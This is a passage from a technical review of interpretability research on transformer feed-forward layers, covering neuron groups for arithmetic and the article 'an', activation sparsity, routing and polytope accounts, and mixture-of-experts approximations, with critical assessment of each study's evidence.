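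| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18 | The 28 neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

These are large effects for so few neurons, but the rest of the model was intact in every test. The study doesn't explain how later layers turn 14 into February. The model also seems to treat Monday as 5 in some tests, and the researchers don't know why.

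The two accounts of arithmetic may partly describe different stages. Layer 18 could compute a sum on circles, and neurons for ranges of answers could then help turn that sum into a token. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, for which the 28 neurons may matter less. For addition, though, "without algorithms" now looks too strong, because the same neurons combine in the same way across four tasks, which is more systematic than a collection of unrelated rules.

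### Searching for groups without choosing a task

Both arithmetic studies began with a task that the researchers had chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that matter together across ordinary text:

1. **Attribution.** They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five neurons per layer with the largest results, ignoring the sign.
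2. **Co-occurrence graph.** They linked two neurons if both appeared in these lists far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. If each appears on 1% of ten million prompts, chance alone would produce about 1,000 joint appearances, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,300 would be more than nine standard deviations above that. The cutoff was eight.
3. **Community detection.** An algorithm called Leiden divided the graph into groups with dense links inside them. The team ran it at six levels of detail, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that had been on the lists for more than 20% of prompts.
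4. **Causal tests.** They tested the groups on about ten million new prompts, using the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after an intervention.

A group can span many layers, so the team tested it on different subsets of its layers. It had to pass three tests on the same prompt and the same layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
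|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

Layer necessity guards against an empty success. If the prediction barely depended on the chosen layers, almost any group would pass the sufficiency test.

To check the attribution step, the team looked for the arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons.

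### Six neurons that act after "an"

One group has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. It makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the group it is "crucial".

The team tested the group on 8,000 random prompts ending in the article "an", whether or not the group had passed the three tests on them. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. When the team kept the six neurons and four always-on ones and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. With only the four always-on neurons left, it was 3.15, so the six neurons account for nearly all of what these layers contribute to the prediction at that token.

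Some "an" prompts don't depend on the group. For instance, the model can still predict "example" after "to give you an" because the whole phrase is so common.

The six neurons are partly interchangeable. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They zeroed the other neurons in the six layers, except for the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
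|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 still produces most of the group's effect when the other five are removed, yet removing it alone from the full group changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the six mattered.

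Other groups have less redundancy. In a group of seven neurons that helps copy names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model do such groups explain?

Thousands of groups passed the tests on at least some prompts. One, with nine neurons, chooses between "is" and "are" after "there". Another, with 42 neurons, supports multiplication and division, including finding that 799 = 17 × 47. A language model sorted 5,281 of the groups by function and assigned 42% to the category of common phrases, such as "each other". Grammar groups made up 3% of those sorted but covered 15% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. The team treats the labels as illustrative because they may be wrong or too broad.

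On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share was 8.7% when a single group had to pass in at least four layers together, and 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. Groups of at most 16 neurons reached 6.7%, so most of the coverage doesn't depend on large groups.

A prompt counts towards these percentages even if 31 of the 32 layers remain unexplained, and the tests leave attention and all earlier tokens untouched, so the groups don't fully explain a tenth of the model's predictions. Each prompt also has many chances to count, because the team tried many groups and several subsets of layers. In a smaller run, groups with their neurons shuffled within each layer covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. Some shuffled groups may have passed because they contained one powerful neuron, so the 2.9% may not be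 purely luck. The difference is still good evidence that many neurons belong together.

The thresholds also affect coverage. If the model originally gives the next token a probability of 1, a divergence of 0.7 means that this probability has fallen to about 0.5, and a divergence of 0.2 means about 0.82. A group that makes a smaller but consistent contribution therefore fails the necessity test, as does any group whose contribution other layers can replace.

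Zero ablation could bias the results in both directions. Zeroing thousands of neurons at once is so unnatural that a group that does carry out the computation could fail the sufficiency test. A neuron that has a similar nonzero activation on most text could seem necessary because later layers are tuned to that activation. Setting aside the always-on neurons reduces this second problem, but repeating the tests with mean ablation would be a useful check.

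The remaining 90% of prompts may involve groups that the search missed. It kept only five neurons per layer, covered only the last token, and could place each neuron in only one group at each level of detail. Rare behaviours may also have had too few prompts. But many predictions may depend on large numbers of neurons that each have a small effect, in which case better search methods wouldn't find small groups.

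A computation spread across many neurons could still be interpretable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the sparsity of neuron activations but did not look for groups of neurons. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

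This leaves 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer, still far too many for a person to read one by one. The result may also depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss, and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. Despite the smaller share, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons. Groups capped at 128 neurons might therefore explain less of a larger model.

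Tigges and colleagues also used circuits to work out what individual neurons do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron can therefore have the same function in two passages that look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap describe a Llama neuron that promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

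Descriptions of the Qwen neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, where 100% is the largest repair possible. The descriptions work best for strong activations, and some neurons have several unrelated roles.

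### Describing groups automatically

Researchers usually sort the neurons in a circuit into groups by hand, as Arora and colleagues did for the Dallas question. *ADAG*, a system from the same team, automates both the sorting and the descriptions. It gives each neuron two profiles on every prompt: how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens.

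These profiles include effects that a neuron's top passages and output vector may not show. In a test on ordinary text, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. For more than half of the predictions tested, the first-layer neuron that contributed most did so from an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

To compare two neurons, *ADAG* calculates the cosine similarity a between their input profiles and b between their output profiles, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

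similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. Two neurons therefore need both similar causes and similar effects to end up in the same group. The system averages this similarity over prompts and uses it to divide the neurons into however many groups the researchers choose. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every likely answer, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard grouping method.

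Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs and score the descriptions by simulation, as for single neurons. On the eight groups that people had picked out for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, about the same as a human expert's 0.78. For outputs, they scored 0.81, compared with the expert's 0.65. The comparison favours the system because it kept the best of 20 attempts according to the same scorer, while the expert's descriptions were not selected this way.

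The team also ran the whole process on questions about state capitals, with 64 groups. On the Dallas question, zeroing a group that *ADAG* had labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when zeroed alone. These groups could still matter in combination, as the "an" neurons do, but the tests didn't check this.

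## Does a feed-forward layer work as a set of switches?

Researchers can also describe a layer's neurons together, without interpreting any of them. In a routing account, which neurons are on determines the linear map that the layer applies to its input. This description is exact for a ReLU layer.

### One affine map for each pattern

ReLU multiplies a positive number by 1 and a negative number by 0. For a given input x, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Then

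MLP(x) = W_out · D · (W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

= (W_out · D · W_in) · x + (W_out · D · b_in + b_out)

While the pattern D stays the same, the layer applies one affine map, which is a fixed matrix plus a fixed constant vector.

In the three-neuron layer from the first section, the map when only A and C are on is Mx + (−1, 1), where M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, −1). Each pattern has its own map:

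| Neurons on | Output |
|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) |
| A | (0, x₁) |
| B | (2x₂ − 2x₁, 0) |
| A and B | (2x₂ − 2x₁, x₁) |
| A and C | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, 1 − x₂) |
| B and C | (3x₂ − x₁ − 1, 1 − x₁ − x₂) |
| A, B and C | (3x₂ − x₁ − 1, 1 − x₂) |

Each neuron's threshold is a straight line, and the three lines cut the plane into seven regions, each with its own on/off pattern. The eighth pattern, with only C on, can't occur because any input that turns C on also turns on A or B.

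The output doesn't jump when an input crosses one of these lines. At C's threshold, where x₁ + x₂ = 1, the formulas for "A" and "A and C" both give (0, x₁). Turning a neuron on changes how the output responds to further changes in the input.

*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) proves that a large class of deep networks is piecewise affine, so the whole network acts as one affine map for any given input. In an image classifier, each row of that map's matrix is a template for one class, which the network compares with the image. Each ReLU feed-forward layer in a transformer is also piecewise affine, but the transformer as a whole isn't, because attention and normalisation aren't.

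Like the key-value algebra, this result holds for random weights, so it isn't evidence that the patterns mean anything. A layer with 3,072 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁷² patterns. If nearly every token had its own pattern, a list of the maps would be about as long as the text. The routing account is useful only if the patterns have some order, for example if few neurons are on at once, if neurons turn on in groups, or if the states of a handful of neurons predict the rest.

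### What smooth activations and gating change

Most current models don't use ReLU. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extend the theory to smooth functions by replacing the yes-or-no choice of region with a probability. For a neuron with pre-activation z, "on" gets a score of z and "off" a score of 0, so the probability of "on" is

e^z / (e^z + 1) = sigmoid(z)

The neuron's output is then z · sigmoid(z), the Swish function. At z = 4 the probability, sigmoid(z), is 0.98, so the neuron is almost fully on, but at z = 0.5 the probability is only 0.62. A smooth neuron therefore acts like a switch only when its input is far from the threshold.

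Gating makes a bigger difference, because even with a ReLU gate, an active gated neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input. Each pattern therefore selects a quadratic formula instead of an affine one. For example, the gated neuron from the first section has an activation of −x₁x₂ whenever x₁ is positive. Doubling the input quadruples this activation, so the gate's strength matters as well as whether it is open.

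### How many neurons are on at once?

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) measured how many neurons turn on for each token in T5, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. Before training, about half of the neurons were on for a given token. After training, an average of 2.7% were on, or about 83 of the 3,072 in each layer. Most neurons still turned on for some tokens. In the first layer, every neuron turned on for some of the roughly 410,000 tokens tested, but 93.5% were on for less than a tenth of the tokens. Larger models had a smaller share of their neurons on, although wider layers had more active neurons in total.

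Sparse activity makes a routing account shorter, but it isn't evidence that the routes are meaningful, with each token activating the few neurons relevant to it. Li and colleagues also trained an image model on completely random labels, and fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were on. They suspect that the training process itself pushes activations down.

Activations in gated models are almost never exactly zero, so researchers measure how many they can remove without damaging the model. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activations to zero and looked for the largest share they could remove while keeping 99% of a model's accuracy on nine tasks. The share was 52% in Llama 3.1 8B, which leaves about 6,900 neurons per layer that the model still needs. In Gemma 3, it rose from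 50% in the smallest model to 74% in the largest.

The gates themselves don't look much like switches. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 28% of the gate values could be zeroed, compared with 37% of the coordinates of the layer's input, even though no activation function had pushed those coordinates towards zero. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the two shares were about equal.

In some newer models, many activations are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of the activations are zero in Nemotron-H 8B, which uses a squared ReLU. (Squaring also makes the formula for each pattern quadratic.) *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) used a training penalty on activations that left fewer than 30 nonzero activations per layer on average, though the number varied widely between layers and between tokens. How closely a layer resembles a set of switches therefore depends heavily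 on its activation function and training.

### Can the neurons be sorted into experts?

If neurons turn on in groups, a model could skip the groups it doesn't need for a token, as a mixture-of-experts model does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, converted ordinary T5 models in this way, after fine-tuning them on a task:

1. They measured how strongly each pair of neurons was active together on the task's training examples, and divided each layer into groups of 32 neurons that tended to be active together.
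2. They trained a small router to predict each group's total activation from the layer's input, and ran only the groups with the highest predictions.

The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters. Zhang and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers are naturally mixtures of experts, but their baselines suggest a more modest conclusion. The table shows T5-Large's accuracy on three tasks when it uses a fifth of its neurons. The "ideal" router chooses based on the true activations.

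| Grouping | Router | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all neurons) | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| By shared activity | Trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| By shared activity | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |

With the ideal router, even random groups kept more than 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the saving therefore comes from how few neurons are strongly active, whichever groups they are in. With the trained router, grouping neurons by shared activity added 1.3 to 4 points, which is evidence of some real structure. The router also selected some groups more often than others, with rates in T5-Small ranging from less than 10% of inputs to more than 80%.

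The method needs neurons that output exactly zero when inactive, so the team first had to convert BERT from GELU to ReLU with some further training. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) applies the same idea to gated models, using the gates to divide the neurons into experts.

### How much does a layer need its nonlinearity?

If the same neurons were on for every token, a ReLU layer would be a single affine map. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) tested how close real layers come to this. For each layer, Balogh fitted the affine map that best predicted the layer's output on 10,000 tokens, then replaced the layer with that map.

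In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one of the 36 layers raised perplexity by less than 4%. In Pythia 2.8B, the smallest increase from replacing one layer was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%. The small increases apply only to replacing one layer at a time. Replacing 12 middle layers of GPT-2 Medium together raised perplexity by 246% before any retraining.

Balogh then trained a simple classifier to choose between the affine map and the full layer for each token. In GPT-2 models, the classifier could send 25% to 56% of tokens to the affine map in a given layer while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Yet it was barely better than chance at identifying the tokens for which the full layer mattered, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61. High accuracy was unnecessary because the replacement barely worsens predictions for most tokens. In the GPT-2 Medium layer where the replacement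 does the least harm, using the affine map for every token raises perplexity by 1.6%, so using it for a random 40% of tokens should raise perplexity by only about 0.6%.

Balogh also found no clear boundary between tokens that need the nonlinearity and tokens that don't. At first, function words such as "the" seemed to need it more, but this pattern disappeared in further tests. Of 221 tokens that seemed to need it in one set of Wikipedia articles, 149 occurred often enough in another set to check, and only 47 of these still seemed to need it. When Balogh sorted the layer's inputs into 20 clusters, every cluster contained a mix of both kinds.

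The paper also claims that the nonlinearity in four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium was "actively harmful". After fine-tuning, a version that could mix the affine map and the full layer in those four layers had 17.3% lower perplexity than the original model. But fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, and fine-tuning a version with only affine maps in those layers lowered it by 13.5%, so removing the nonlinearity completely was slightly worse than keeping it.

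### Seven neurons that are usually on

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small form a binary switch that determines whether a token gets nonlinear processing. Balogh again fitted the best affine map, this time using the size of its error on each token to measure how nonlinear the layer's output was. He counted a neuron as on if its activation was above 0.1.

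Seven neurons were on for 75–99% of the most linear quarter of tokens, but for only 16–26% of the most nonlinear twentieth. Neuron 2123 showed the opposite pattern and was on for 0.4% of the first group and 80.7% of the second. Balogh calls the seven "consensus" neurons and neuron 2123 an "exception handler". To test whether the consensus neurons predict when the layer matters, Balogh removed the whole layer's output and compared the rise in perplexity across tokens with different numbers of these neurons on.

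| Consensus neurons on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Perplexity cost of removing the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Balogh ran two controls. The first repeated the count with 1,000 random sets, each containing seven neurons that are often on and one that is rarely on. Neuron 2123's rate changes by 94 percentage points between the two ends of the table, while the largest change in any random set was 53.5 points. The second used an untrained GPT-2, where neuron 2123 was on for about 78% of tokens however many of the seven were on, so the pattern comes from training.

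The random sets are a weak comparison, though. Balogh chose the eight neurons because their activity differed most between linear and nonlinear tokens, so they were more likely than random neurons to correlate with each other and with the layer's importance. A fairer control would select neurons on one set of texts and test them on another.

### Do these neurons switch anything?

All 3,072 neurons in the layer compute their activations in parallel from the same input, and none receives another's output. So within the layer, neuron 2123 can't detect that the other seven have failed to agree or trigger the full nonlinear computation, although Balogh describes it as doing both. Neuron 2123 and the seven can only respond to related properties of the input.

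The causal test supports this. Setting neuron 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, regardless of how many of the seven neurons were on, and Balogh accepts that the neuron is "diagnostic, not causal". The 43.3% and 10.1% figures come from removing the whole layer, so they show that the seven neurons predict when the layer matters, but not that they control it.

The boundary between the two supposed modes isn't sharp either. The penalty falls fairly steadily from 43.3% to 10.1%, with many tokens in the middle of the range, whereas a two-position switch should produce two levels with little in between.

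Balogh also calls neuron 2123 and the consensus neurons 93–98% mutually exclusive, meaning that both neurons in a pair are on for only 2–7% of the tokens where at least one is on. For neuron 2, one of the consensus neurons, the exclusivity is 95.7%. But neuron 2 is on for 78.3% of all tokens and neuron 2123 for 11.3%, so the figure would be 89% even if the two were independent. They are on together less often than they would be by chance, but neuron 2 is still on for about a third of the tokens that turn on neuron 2123, which is far from the "hard IF/ELSE" that Balogh describes.

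Another test used eight neurons, only one of which is among the seven, to identify the most nonlinear quarter of tokens. A classifier was right 79.2% of the time with on/off values and 78.8% with the full activations, but always guessing "not in the top quarter" would be right 75% of the time. Balogh concludes that reducing the activations to on or off loses essentially nothing. However, neither version learned much beyond that constant guess, so there was little accuracy to lose. When the task was to predict the size of the layer's output, the full activations explained 36% of the variance and the on/off values only 22%.

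Balogh's last argument is that polynomials fit the nonlinear part of the output poorly, explaining at most 6% of the variance in one late layer and 26% in the last. This rules out one simple kind of smooth function, but it doesn't show that the layer makes discrete decisions, because a sum of thousands of GELU neurons is smooth and can still be very hard to fit with a low-degree polynomial.

### A routing program with 27 neurons

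*Darkness Visible*, whose experiments on factual recall appeared earlier, turns the same layer into a short program. The program counts how many of the seven consensus neurons are on and checks whether neuron 2123 is strongly active. If it is, 20 neurons (including 2123) do most of their work, in three groups:

| Group | Neurons | Proposed role | Perplexity change when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Promote common words such as "the" and "and" | +0.2% |
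| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |
| All three groups | 20 | | +2.1% |

Removing the whole layer raised perplexity by 16.9% in the earlier paper, so these 20 neurons seem to account for only a small part of what the layer contributes. Balogh leaves the more than 3,000 other neurons unexplained and says the program describes patterns of activity, not a literal chain of causes.

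The paper also argues that the layer hurts predictions when at least five consensus neurons are on, because it then lowers the average probability of the correct next token. The paper suggests that skipping the layer when all seven are on would improve predictions. But the earlier paper found that removing the layer on those tokens raised perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true, because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose the layer raises the probability of one correct token from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers that of another from 0.90 to 0.85. The average probability falls by 0.02, but the average loss also falls, by about 0.32. Since models are trained to reduce this loss, the layer is still useful.

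Other differences between the two papers are harder to reconcile:

- **Thresholds.** In the first paper, neuron 2123 is above 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and above 1.0 on 6.2%. In the second, the figures are 70.9% and 11.3%. The second paper ignores the sign of the activation at the lower threshold, which could explain part of the first difference. It can't explain the second, because GELU never goes below about −0.17.
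- **Exclusivity.** In the second paper, five of the seven consensus neurons are on about as often when neuron 2123 is on as they are overall. In the first, neuron 2 is on less than half as often as usual.
- **Layers.** The first paper finds the consensus structure in six of the 12 layers, but the second finds nothing comparable outside the last. The second paper looked for neurons that turn on together, scoring each pair by how much their active tokens overlap. The known neurons in the last layer reached 0.998, but the automatic search reached only 0.123 in that same layer. A search that misses the known structure is weak evidence that other layers have none.

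It is also unclear whether larger models have anything similar. Balogh reports that the pattern didn't appear clearly in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large, and suggests that small layers may be forced into sharper switching. But the test used the same neuron numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 in another model is unrelated, so the test can't show whether that model has its own version of the pattern. In GPT-2 Medium, the test also used a middle layer, whereas *Darkness Visible* predicts the structure in the last one. Balogh leaves the search for each model's own neurons to future work.

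## How do the routing account and the feature account fit together?

A routing account describes a layer by which units are on, while a feature account describes it by which directions are present and how strongly. Both can give the same output for any one input. At the input (1, 0.5), neurons A and C of the three-neuron layer are on, so the routing account uses the formula (x₁ + x₂ − 1, 1 − x₂), which gives (0.5, 0.5). In the factorised version of the same layer, the feature that combines A and C has strength 1 and also writes (0.5, 0.5).

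The tools of the feature account also work by switching units on and off. A transcoder has the same equations as a ReLU layer, so it applies a single affine map within each region of inputs that activate the same set of features. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that the same is true of ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders, and that the inputs that activate a given feature form a union of these regions. The dispute is therefore about whether to describe a layer region by region or feature by feature.

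### The argument for regions

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, argue for using polytopes as the unit of analysis. A polytope is a flat-sided region in which the neurons' on/off pattern stays the same. They label each polytope with its pattern, written as a string of ones and zeros that can cover neurons in several layers.

Their main objection to directions is that scaling a vector can change its effect. If a direction carries the meaning and its length only the strength, doubling the vector should double the effect. The three-neuron layer doesn't behave like this:

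| Input | Neurons on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25) | A | (0, 0.5) |
| (1, 0.5) | A and C | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (2, 1) | A and C | (2, 0) |

All three inputs point in the same direction, but their outputs point in different directions. Similarly, in the vision model InceptionV1, scaling up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar changed the prediction to "cheetah". Regions only partly solve this problem. The last two rows of the table have the same pattern, but their outputs still differ in direction because the formula includes a constant.

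Black and colleagues tested three predictions, with mixed results:

- **Small regions should each have one meaning.** Most clusters of feed-forward activations in GPT-2 Small did, including one for DNA strings. Clustering only the on/off patterns also worked, and one cluster contained different terms for patients in medical trials. But when the team looked for directions in layer 4 with a standard factorisation method, most of these also had a single meaning, although the team had expected such directions to cross many regions.
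- **Boundaries should separate meanings.** In InceptionV1, a straight line between two images' activations crossed more boundaries per unit of distance when the images belonged to different classes. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.
- **Scaling should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense.** This mostly failed. Boundaries were densest about halfway back to zero, yet the class often changed when the team scaled activations up, where boundaries were sparse.

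These results are good evidence that on/off patterns contain information about meaning. They are weaker evidence that regions are better units than directions, since directions did well on the first test too.

### Too many regions to list

The main reply to Black and colleagues is that a network has exponentially more polytopes than neurons, so describing it one polytope at a time takes far longer than describing it one neuron at a time. Sharkey himself later made this point in the discussion of *Sparsify*, his 2024 research agenda.

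Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) gives the general form of this argument. Features would divide up a model's activations as variables divide up a computer's memory, so nobody would have to list every possible state. If a layer has 1,000 features and three are active at a time, there are about 166 million possible combinations, but a researcher might need to describe only the 1,000 features.

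Black and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to break regions into parts that can be understood separately. They reduce the number of regions by clustering similar patterns, but this puts each input in exactly one group, like a dictionary with only one feature active per input. Spanish medical text would then need its own group, separate from other Spanish text and other medical text.

Sharing features between regions reduces accuracy. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder is less accurate than the best piecewise affine autoencoder, which fits separate directions in every region.

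Black and colleagues counter that even a perfect list of input features isn't enough to predict which neurons will turn on when several features occur together. In the three-neuron layer, the input (1, 0) gives (0, 1), and the input (0, 0.5) gives (1, 0). If the layer treated the two inputs independently, their sum, (1, 0.5), would give (1, 1). The sum actually gives (0.5, 0.5), because the two inputs together turn B off and C on. The 1,000 descriptions are therefore enough only if the layer combines features in some simple way. Black and colleagues suggest using both accounts by looking for a dictionary of on/off patterns instead of activations.

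### When can a few experts replace a layer?

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) gives conditions under which features and routes are closely linked. It analyzes when a mixture of m experts, with k active for each input, can approximate a dense layer. In the theorems, the router gives each active expert the same weight, 1/k.

The first theorem concerns inputs that are d-dimensional vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. For these inputs, a mixture with fewer than d/2 active neurons can't closely approximate even the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, unless the number of possible expert combinations is exponential in d.

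The proof looks at one combination of experts at a time:

1. The inputs that the router sends to the same experts form a region. Inside it, the mixture is an ordinary network with fewer than d/2 neurons, so its output depends on fewer than d/2 numbers computed from the input.
2. To return the whole input, the mixture would have to infer the other dimensions from the fact that the input is in this region.
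3. For Gaussian inputs, knowing this helps little. A region that contains a share p of the inputs can fix only about log(1/p) dimensions.
4. Very small regions could fix more dimensions. But when the number of combinations is limited, regions below a certain size contain at most a third of the inputs. On the rest, the mixture loses a substantial part of the input.

The second theorem assumes that each input is a combination of at most k directions from a dictionary of nearly perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_m. This is the structure dictionary learning is used to find. A mixture of experts can then approximate any linear map A with one neuron per expert.

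The proof constructs the mixture. Expert i computes

k · (vᵢ · x) · Avᵢ

and the router picks the experts for the directions present in x. For example, let x = 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₅, with k = 2 and perpendicular directions. Expert 1 outputs 2 × 0.6 × Av₁, and the router's weight of 1/2 reduces this to 0.6Av₁. Expert 5 contributes 0.8Av₅ in the same way. The sum is Ax, so the mixture is exact with two active neurons, however many dimensions x has.

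If the directions overlap slightly, each expert also picks up some of the others' signals. Boix-Adsera expects this error to shrink as 1/√d, but it grows with the number of active directions. For 64 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the construction's typical error for the identity function is about a quarter of the input's length.

In this theorem, a "mixture of experts" is almost the same as a dictionary of features. Each expert detects one direction and writes one fixed vector, as a transcoder feature does. The router must find the active directions, and Boix-Adsera notes that top-k autoencoders already do this with a linear map followed by TopK, which is also how a standard router works. Each active expert then corresponds to one active feature.

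However, a linear map is the easy case, because it treats features independently. An extension of the theorem covers polynomials, in which features can interact. For a quadratic function, expert i computes, apart from the factor k,

(vᵢ · x) · Mᵢx

where Mᵢ is a matrix that belongs to feature i. The feature no longer writes a fixed vector. It switches on a linear map, which then acts on the whole input. The expert needs few neurons only if Mᵢ has a low rank, meaning that its outputs span few dimensions.

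A gated layer is approximately quadratic when its active gates are well above zero and the same neurons stay active. The rank of Mᵢ is then at most the number of gates that feature i affects. So the construction saves a lot only if each feature affects few gates, which researchers could check in real models.

### The distillation tests

To test whether real layers meet such conditions, Boix-Adsera trained small "student" networks to imitate the middle feed-forward layers of Pythia-70M, Gemma 3 270M and Pythia-410M. The students learned from about four million activation vectors recorded on Wikipedia text. Some were ordinary feed-forward layers. Others combined a small, always-active dense network with a mixture of 10,000 or 100,000 one-neuron experts, with active neurons split equally between the two.

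With the same number of active neurons, the mixtures explained much more of the original layer's output than the ordinary students did. In some cases in Gemma and Pythia-410M, a mixture matched an ordinary student with eight times as many active neurons.

As a control, Boix-Adsera repeated the training on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the mixtures' advantage almost disappeared. So their far larger total number of parameters doesn't by itself explain their success. The real activations must have some structure that the covariance doesn't capture.

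That structure could be many tight clusters of activations rather than a dictionary of features. If there were one cluster for each common word, for example, a router could send each cluster to its own experts and would also do much better than on Gaussian data, so the control can't distinguish features from regions.

Counting active neurons also leaves out the computation that has moved from the neurons to the router, which chooses the neurons to use. With 100,000 experts, the router for Pythia-70M uses about 13 million weights on every token, around six times as many as the whole original layer.

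The dense part also improves the fit. With 256 active neurons in Pythia-70M, a pure mixture left 3.0% of the variance unexplained, while an even split between dense and sparse neurons left 2.3%. Boix-Adsera attributes the difference to the dense part making training easier, since a pure mixture could in principle do at least as well. The tests measured reconstruction in one layer of each of three small models, so they don't show how the substitutes would affect the models' predictions. They also don't show that the original neurons are organised into experts, because the students learned new neurons from scratch.

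### Features that switch on linear maps

Anthropic has tried a method with almost the same form as the quadratic experts. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), replace a feed-forward layer with

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) · U_tV_t x, summed over all transforms t

The first factor works like a transcoder feature with the encoder vector e_t, so it is zero for most inputs. The second factor is a low-rank matrix, U_tV_t, applied to the whole input.

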